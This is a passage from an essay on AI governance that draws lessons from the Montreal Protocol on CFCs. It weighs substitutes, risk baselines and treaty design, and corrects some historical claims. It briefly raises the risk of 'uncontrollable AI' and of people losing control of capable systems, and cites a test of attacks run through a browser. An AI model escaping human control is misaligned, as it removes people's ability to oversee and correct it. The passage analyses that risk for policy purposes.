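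Substitutes are also harder to find for AI than for CFCs, which manufacturers could replace in many sprays with butane or a pump. Replacing the most capable AI model with a smaller one may not remove much of the danger. In OpenAI's browser test, the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 50.5% of attempts, almost as often as Astra. A model with the useful skills but not the dangerous ones would be a better substitute, but OpenAI's restrictions show that this is difficult to achieve when attackers and defenders need the same skill.

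One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI, unlike climate, has no baseline that excludes efforts to reduce the risk. Climate scientists can define a world without efforts to cut emissions, and ozone modellers could likewise hold CFC releases constant and calculate what would follow. AI developers, however, work on control and reliability as part of making a product that people will buy. A "70% chance of catastrophe on the present course" therefore includes a guess about how much safety work companies will do anyway.

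Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a podcast episode with the ozone scientist Susan Solomon, presents the Montreal Protocol as a hopeful model for governing uncontrollable AI. Its description says 198 countries came together in 1987, but by EPA's count 24 signed that year and the rest joined later. The smaller number may be more encouraging for AI, since it means an agreement could start with the countries that matter most.

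The description also starts the story with the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, although the American ban on CFCs in spray cans came seven years earlier, and DuPont supported a limit on CFCs in 1986 without citing a measured loss. Readers might conclude from that version that governments act once a disaster becomes visible. Waiting for an equivalent of the ozone hole would be a poor plan for AI, because the visible event might be the catastrophe.

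Tom Dlal made the opposite argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He called the Montreal Protocol a misleading guide to AI because it was an exceptionally easy case, with a concentrated industry, few factories and simple substitutes. A commenter pointed out that a handful of companies in one country make the leading AI models, which weakens his point about concentration but not the one about substitutes. He also overstated how easy the problem looked at the time, since in 1988 DuPont still expected to need five more years to replace CFCs in refrigeration.

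Florian Jehn, who compares ozone with climate change and does not discuss AI, puts more weight on the treaty's design. The Protocol restricted CFC trade with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join risked losing its supply. Following the economist Scott Barrett, he also explains why an uncertain danger limit makes agreement harder. If every country knows where the danger begins, each has good reason to stay below that point as long as the others do, but if nobody knows, each can assume the highest plausible limit and leave others to make the sacrifices. Negotiators on AI would face a severe form of this problem, because nobody has established how capable a system can become before people lose control of it.
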